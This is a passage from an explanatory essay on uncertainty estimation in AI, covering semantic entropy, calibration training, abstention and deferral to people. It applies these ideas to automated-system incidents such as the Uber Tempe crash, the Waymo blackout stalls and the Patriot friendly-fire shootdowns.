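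Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as reading X-rays from a different scanner. Ensembles of *foundation models*, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to a task, were the best calibrated overall. For a single model, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated pictures to the held-out set used for calibration. Methods designed for shift did not reliably beat simpler ones, and improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar pictures.

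Uncertainty estimates have therefore improved since 2019, but mostly for familiar categories under new conditions. Neither of the two newer image studies measures calibration on pictures outside a model's categories.

### Stated confidence and semantic entropy

The easiest way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to have it state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. The model produces this number the same way it produces the rest of its text, and training may have done little to make the number accurate. Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. In 2025, stated confidence was very inaccurate on the unfamiliar, specialized topics of Humanity's Last Exam.

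*Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures a model's uncertainty by how much its answers vary in meaning. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten. A second program groups answers that imply each other, treating them as having the same meaning. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the distribution of answers across these groups.

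Suppose we ask a model ten times where someone was born, and five answers mean Lyon, three Nice and two Paris. The semantic entropy is about 1.5 bits. If all ten answers mean Lyon but each is worded differently, the semantic entropy is 0. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 3.3 bits, making the model look uncertain even though its answers agree.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for entropy that ignores meaning. It needs no labeled examples, so it doesn't depend on having examples that cover an unfamiliar topic.

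Semantic entropy can detect errors only when a model's answers vary. It would have flagged DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday. On the medical questions in mARC-QA, however, models often repeated the same wrong answer. If 14 of 15 answers agree, the entropy is only 0.35 bits, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. Semantic entropy is therefore more useful for questions about obscure facts than for questions that look familiar but differ in one decisive detail.

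### Probes and training for calibration

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record its activations, and train the probe to predict which of the model's answers are right. Using the trained probe takes almost no extra computation, whereas semantic entropy requires the model to generate many answers to each question.

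The probe also learns from past cases, which limits its reliability on new ones. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it knew the answer to a question before seeing any proposed answer. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of questions but were poorly calibrated on them. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, and these generalized better to new topics. They presumably still miss errors that the model repeats, as semantic entropy does.

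Developers can also reward accurate confidence during training. In a method from Damani and colleagues in 2025, a model writes an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also still gains from finding better answers. A reward for correctness alone would be 0.6 on average whatever confidence the model stated.

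Damani and colleagues found that training with this reward made models much better calibrated without making them less accurate. Calibration also improved on types of questions not used in training, though the remaining errors there were often large. This is expected because the reward corrects confidence only on the training questions.

Another training method preserved calibration well under a milder shift. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one set of science questions and testing it on three other question sets. These are all fairly conventional tests, so the result offers little evidence about altered or unanswerable questions.

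### When every hypothesis is wrong

Ensembles and Bayesian networks measure doubt among the hypotheses they contain. They don't measure the chance that all of those hypotheses are wrong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, make this objection by splitting a model's expected error into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias + variance.

*Variance* is how much the predictions differ from one another, and *bias* is how far their average is from the truth. Suppose five networks predict temperatures of 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 degrees when the true value is 30. The variance is 0.4 and the squared bias is 100. An ensemble's disagreement measures only the variance, since calculating the bias requires knowing the true temperature.

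Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a curve that was hard to learn in one region. The members made similar errors there, so their disagreement stayed low. The ensemble treated the mismatch between its predictions and the data as noise, although the data had almost none. Its total uncertainty still gave some warning, but a user would wrongly conclude from it that more data wouldn't help. The problem is worse for a novel input, because there may be no nearby training data to reveal a mismatch.

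Bayesians can reply that the problem is too small a set of hypotheses. *JUCAL* (2026) argues that ensembles misclassify a model's own limitations as noise when the models are too simple, and that sufficiently expressive models remove this problem. Jiménez and colleagues accept that large networks can represent almost any function, but point out that training on limited data has to favor some functions over others, which can push all the ensemble's members toward the same error. Their answer seems right for novel inputs. Where there is no data, the members' shared preference determines their predictions, however many other functions they could have represented.

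Another Bayesian reply is to reserve some probability for "something else". Invented numbers for the 1999 encephalitis outbreak in New York show how this could work. Suppose mass bird deaths have a 1% chance of occurring if the cause is any virus on the laboratory's list, and a 25% chance if the cause is unlisted. Suppose also that repeated genetic tests for St. Louis encephalitis have a 10% chance of all coming back negative if that is the disease, and are certain to come back negative if it is not.

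| | St. Louis encephalitis | Another listed virus | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After the bird deaths | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| After the negative tests | 21% | 21% | 58% |

Without the last column, the bird deaths would have left St. Louis encephalitis at 91%, because both listed explanations predict them equally badly. After the negative tests, the two listed explanations would have been at 50% each, leaving no probability for the true explanation.

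The 25% figure is a problem because nobody can calculate how likely an unspecified cause is to kill birds. At 1%, the deaths would again have provided no evidence, and at a much higher figure, almost any oddity would point to something unknown. The reply shows how to reason about missing hypotheses, but it leaves the most important number to judgment. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had noted a related limit of Bayesian averaging in 2016. It assumes that the true model is among the candidates, and even an exact calculation may fail when the inputs shift.

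Agreement among people can mislead in the same way. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the coordinator's claim that the aircraft was descending. Suppose each report of a descent is nine times as likely if the aircraft is descending as if it is not. Four independent reports would multiply the odds of a descent by 9⁴, or 6,561. If the other three were only repeating what they had heard, as Crowe thought possible, all four reports together would multiply the odds by 9.

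Counting the reports would have shown no disagreement in either case. Members of an ensemble share training data much as the crew shared an audio circuit, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests.

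## What happens after a warning: abstaining, deferring and acting in time

A warning helps only if someone still has time to act on it and a safer option than carrying on. A doctor who learns that a diagnosis is doubtful can usually order another test, but the captain of the Vincennes had under four minutes to decide whether to fire. The argument for a technical remedy depends on both conditions, and a better detector doesn't guarantee either.

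### Chow's rule for abstaining

*Abstention* means declining to answer or act when confidence is too low. The standard rule for when to abstain goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, and it compares the expected cost of answering with the cost of not answering. Say that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs *c*. If the best available answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. The judge should therefore answer only if

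1 − *p* < *c*, which means *p* > 1 − *c*.

In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for abstaining is 0.2 times the penalty for a wrong answer, so a classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. It should answer at either 88% or 96%, so its confidence doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold.

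The penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models follow the same rule. With a penalty of 3, declining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and an error scores 4 points less. That ratio of one quarter gives the 75% confidence threshold for answering.

The rule requires the true probability, which judges tend to get wrong in novel situations. The judge from the first section is 90% sure of everything. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, that judge answers all ten novel cases and gets nine wrong, for a total penalty of 9. A judge who knew that its accuracy on those cases was 10% would abstain on all ten, for a total penalty of 2.

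*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes abstaining because a case is ambiguous from abstaining because it is unlike the training data. A confidence threshold can miss unfamiliar cases, such as the airplane labeled "cat", so developers can put a separate filter in front of the classifier to reject them. The filter works with any model, even one already in use. But it doesn't take the model's answers into account, so it can't learn which familiar cases the model gets wrong. Developers can instead add "reject" as an extra output and train the model to classify and reject at the same time, which may work better but is harder to design.

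### Passing the case to a person

*Deferral* means passing a case to another judge, usually a person. A simple system defers whenever the model is unsure. In *learning to defer*, the system also estimates how likely the person is to be right. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the best rule when every error costs the same and asking is free:

defer if P(person is right | case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | case).

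A model that is 80% likely to be right should defer to a doctor who gets 90% of such cases right, but not to one who gets 70% right. A common way to train a model to do this is to add a "defer" output alongside the ordinary labels. Training raises the score of the correct label as usual, and also raises the score of "defer" on every example the doctor got right.

People's accuracy can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which *specificity*, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A model that correctly cleared 77% of healthy patients should defer to the radiologists on those patients in the early morning but not in the late morning. They built a system that tracks how the person did on recent cases. It beat ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, though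 the experts were simulated.

Neither version solves the problem of novelty, because the system's estimate of a person's reliability also comes from past cases. Suppose that on some new kind of case the model would be right 10% of the time and a doctor 30%. Deferring would be better than using the model's answer, but the doctor would still be wrong 70% of the time. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, abstaining is much better than either. But a system trained on similar-looking cases, 85% of which the doctor got right, will still defer, and the doctor may be just as confident.

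*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulates two experts who each know certain kinds of input and guess at random on the rest. A good system learns which expert to ask about each kind of input, but if neither expert knew about a case, it could only choose between guesses. Something like this happened in New York in 1999, when the specialists who took over the encephalitis cases first tested only for the viruses they expected.

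A person's answer can also make things worse, even in a fairly ordinary case. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transportation safety board, the car then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

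Self-driving companies told US Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. It also reports that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how often deferral corrects an error and how often it introduces one.

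### Tempe: a pause to prevent false alarms

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
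|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

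The software never labeled her a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it didn't detect that she was crossing the road.

The changing labels could have served as a warning. At 3.9 seconds the car was 243 feet away, and by a rough calculation it needed 140 feet to stop within the software's braking limits. A rule to slow down for any nearby object whose label keeps changing would probably have left enough room to stop, though it would also have slowed the car for many harmless objects.

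With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency and began what Uber called *action suppression*. For one second it held back braking while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began. By the time the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and in that situation the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, not hard braking. The car was traveling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

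Removing the pause alone would have changed fairly little, because most of the useful time had passed before the software detected an emergency. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. If it had started braking at 1.2 seconds within those limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

The operator was supposed to be the backup, but she had been looking down toward her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also faulted Uber's safety culture, including its failure to guard against *automation complacency*, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's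 history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable.

### San Francisco: hundreds of cars with the same question

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could usually handle the dark signals, but they sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them.

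In a filing to California regulators, Waymo (2026) said the surge in requests came at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended rides at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Ordinary traffic caused some of these stops, and more than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

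Stopping had serious consequences for other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because of a stopped Waymo car, and another car that blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

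Remote help works well when cars run into trouble at different times. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, a car asking alone gets an answer almost at once, but the last of 829 cars asking together waits about six minutes, even if there are no other requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since waiting for confirmation was a sensible rule until hundreds of cars had to do it at once.

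In Chow's terms, abstaining had become more harmful. If a needless stop normally does a hundredth as much harm as a wrong crossing, a car should ask unless it is 99% sure. If stops do five times as much harm because they block crowded streets, 95% is enough. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars more context and reduces their requests. It has also set up an alert for surges in requests, so staff can step in before the queue grows.

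### Patriot: a label the crews accepted

Patriot is an American air-defense system whose software labels the objects its radar tracks and, in automatic mode, fires at them unless someone intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The jet's identification equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about, so it didn't identify the jet as friendly. The battery also lacked the codes for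 a second identification mode, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognizing false alarms. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Waiting might therefore have prevented the mistake, even without a better detector.

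Commanders then tried to build in a delay. They put launchers on standby so that the software could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire, explains Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on work as an Army psychologist on Patriot since the late 1970s. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track that the software labeled a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries under the headquarters were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18.

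Standby was a good default, but ending it also removed the last human decision. The officer had either forgotten this or never known it. The Army's inquiry recommended a reprimand for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight bias.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. In this war, friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare labeling error was likely to occur. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new displays, software and training.

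### How people respond to automated judgments

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough weight to other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, concludes that a system's interface design contributes to it even among highly trained users such as pilots. The Patriot crews fit this description, but they had instructions to trust the software, so they may have been following orders more than showing a bias.

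The incidents don't show how strong the bias is. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, or two out of 11. That figure leaves out any wrong labels that crews rejected, so it isn't the rate at which they accept wrong labels. The other nine targets were real missiles. With a minute to decide and their own lives apparently at stake, people could reasonably act on a label with that record. Part of the mistake was giving them so little other information.

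Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such systems. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

False alarms, by contrast, can lead people to ignore warnings, often called the *cry-wolf effect*. A simple model with invented numbers shows why the most sensitive detector may not be the most useful. Suppose people act on a detector's alarms only as often as those alarms have proved right.

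| | Dangerous cases flagged | Alarms that are right | Dangerous cases people act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive detector | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Selective detector | 70% | 80% | 56% |

People rarely follow a formula so exactly, and in an emergency they may respond to every alarm. But if they respond less often, they lose some of the benefit of a more sensitive detector. False alarms can affect engineers in a similar way. Uber's engineers dealt with them by adding the pause, which delayed the car's reaction to every alarm.

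Displaying the system's uncertainty might help with both problems. Operators are less likely to think an alarm is broken if it was marked "20% likely" and turns out to be false, and a label marked "60% likely" gives them a reason to check it. But the percentage has to be accurate under current conditions. Patriot's criteria were too broad for the threat from Iraq, so a percentage based on them could have been as misleading as the label. People may also disregard the number if they have no other way to check the label. After the war, the Army began teaching Patriot operators how to query the system to confirm or reject its labels.

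### Safe defaults and actions that can't be undone

A car that doesn't know what it is looking at can usually slow down or stop. A captain who believes that a fighter is attacking has no such default, because he sees waiting as dangerous too. Chow's rule has to be adapted for him, since both acting and not acting can be disastrous. If *A* is the harm from acting needlessly and *B* is the harm from failing to act when necessary, he should act only if the probability of danger is above

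*A* / (*A* + *B*).

The figures below are invented. The first two rows are in arbitrary units of harm, and the last is in lives, assuming 290 people on an airliner and 50 sailors who would die in an attack.

| Action | Harm if needless | Harm of failing to act | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down gently | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Brake hard in traffic | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Fire at an aircraft | 290 | 50 | 85% |

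Slowing down does little harm and is easy to reverse, so a car should do it on very slight evidence. Uber's software responded only to an emergency, although it could have slowed the car several seconds earlier. An irreversible action such as firing needs much stronger evidence. On the earlier estimates for the Vincennes, a captain who required such evidence would have held fire with correct data, which put the probability of an attack at 24%, and fired after the false reports, which raised it to 99.99%. On Crowe's more pessimistic view of how attackers behave, even correct data would have put the probability at 94%, enough to justify firing.

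A probability above the threshold isn't enough to justify acting now if waiting would bring better evidence. Suppose the captain puts the chance of an attack at 90%, which is above the threshold. Firing now leads to 0.1 × 290 = 29 expected deaths. If he waits ten seconds for another altitude report, an attacker has a 5% chance of getting through, which adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 50 = 2.25 expected deaths. Suppose the report exposes an airliner half the time and never mistakes an attacker for one. The remaining risk of shooting down an airliner then adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 290 = 14.5 expected deaths. Waiting is better because it leads to about 17 expected deaths in total, compared with 29 for firing now.

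If the delay gave an attacker a 50% chance of getting through, waiting would lead to 37 deaths on average, and the captain should fire. He therefore needs to know how dangerous the next few seconds are as well as how likely an attack is. Riley waited 44 seconds on the Gloucester for a second radar to measure the altitude, and the Tornado would probably have survived if the crew that shot it down had waited about as long.

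An action can be reversible for one party but not for another. A stopped Waymo car can start again, but the ambulance cannot recover the 40 minutes it lost. Pulling over is the usual fallback when a car loses contact with its remote staff, but it works only if the car can get out of the way without their help.

Holding fire can also be dangerous. After the F-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.
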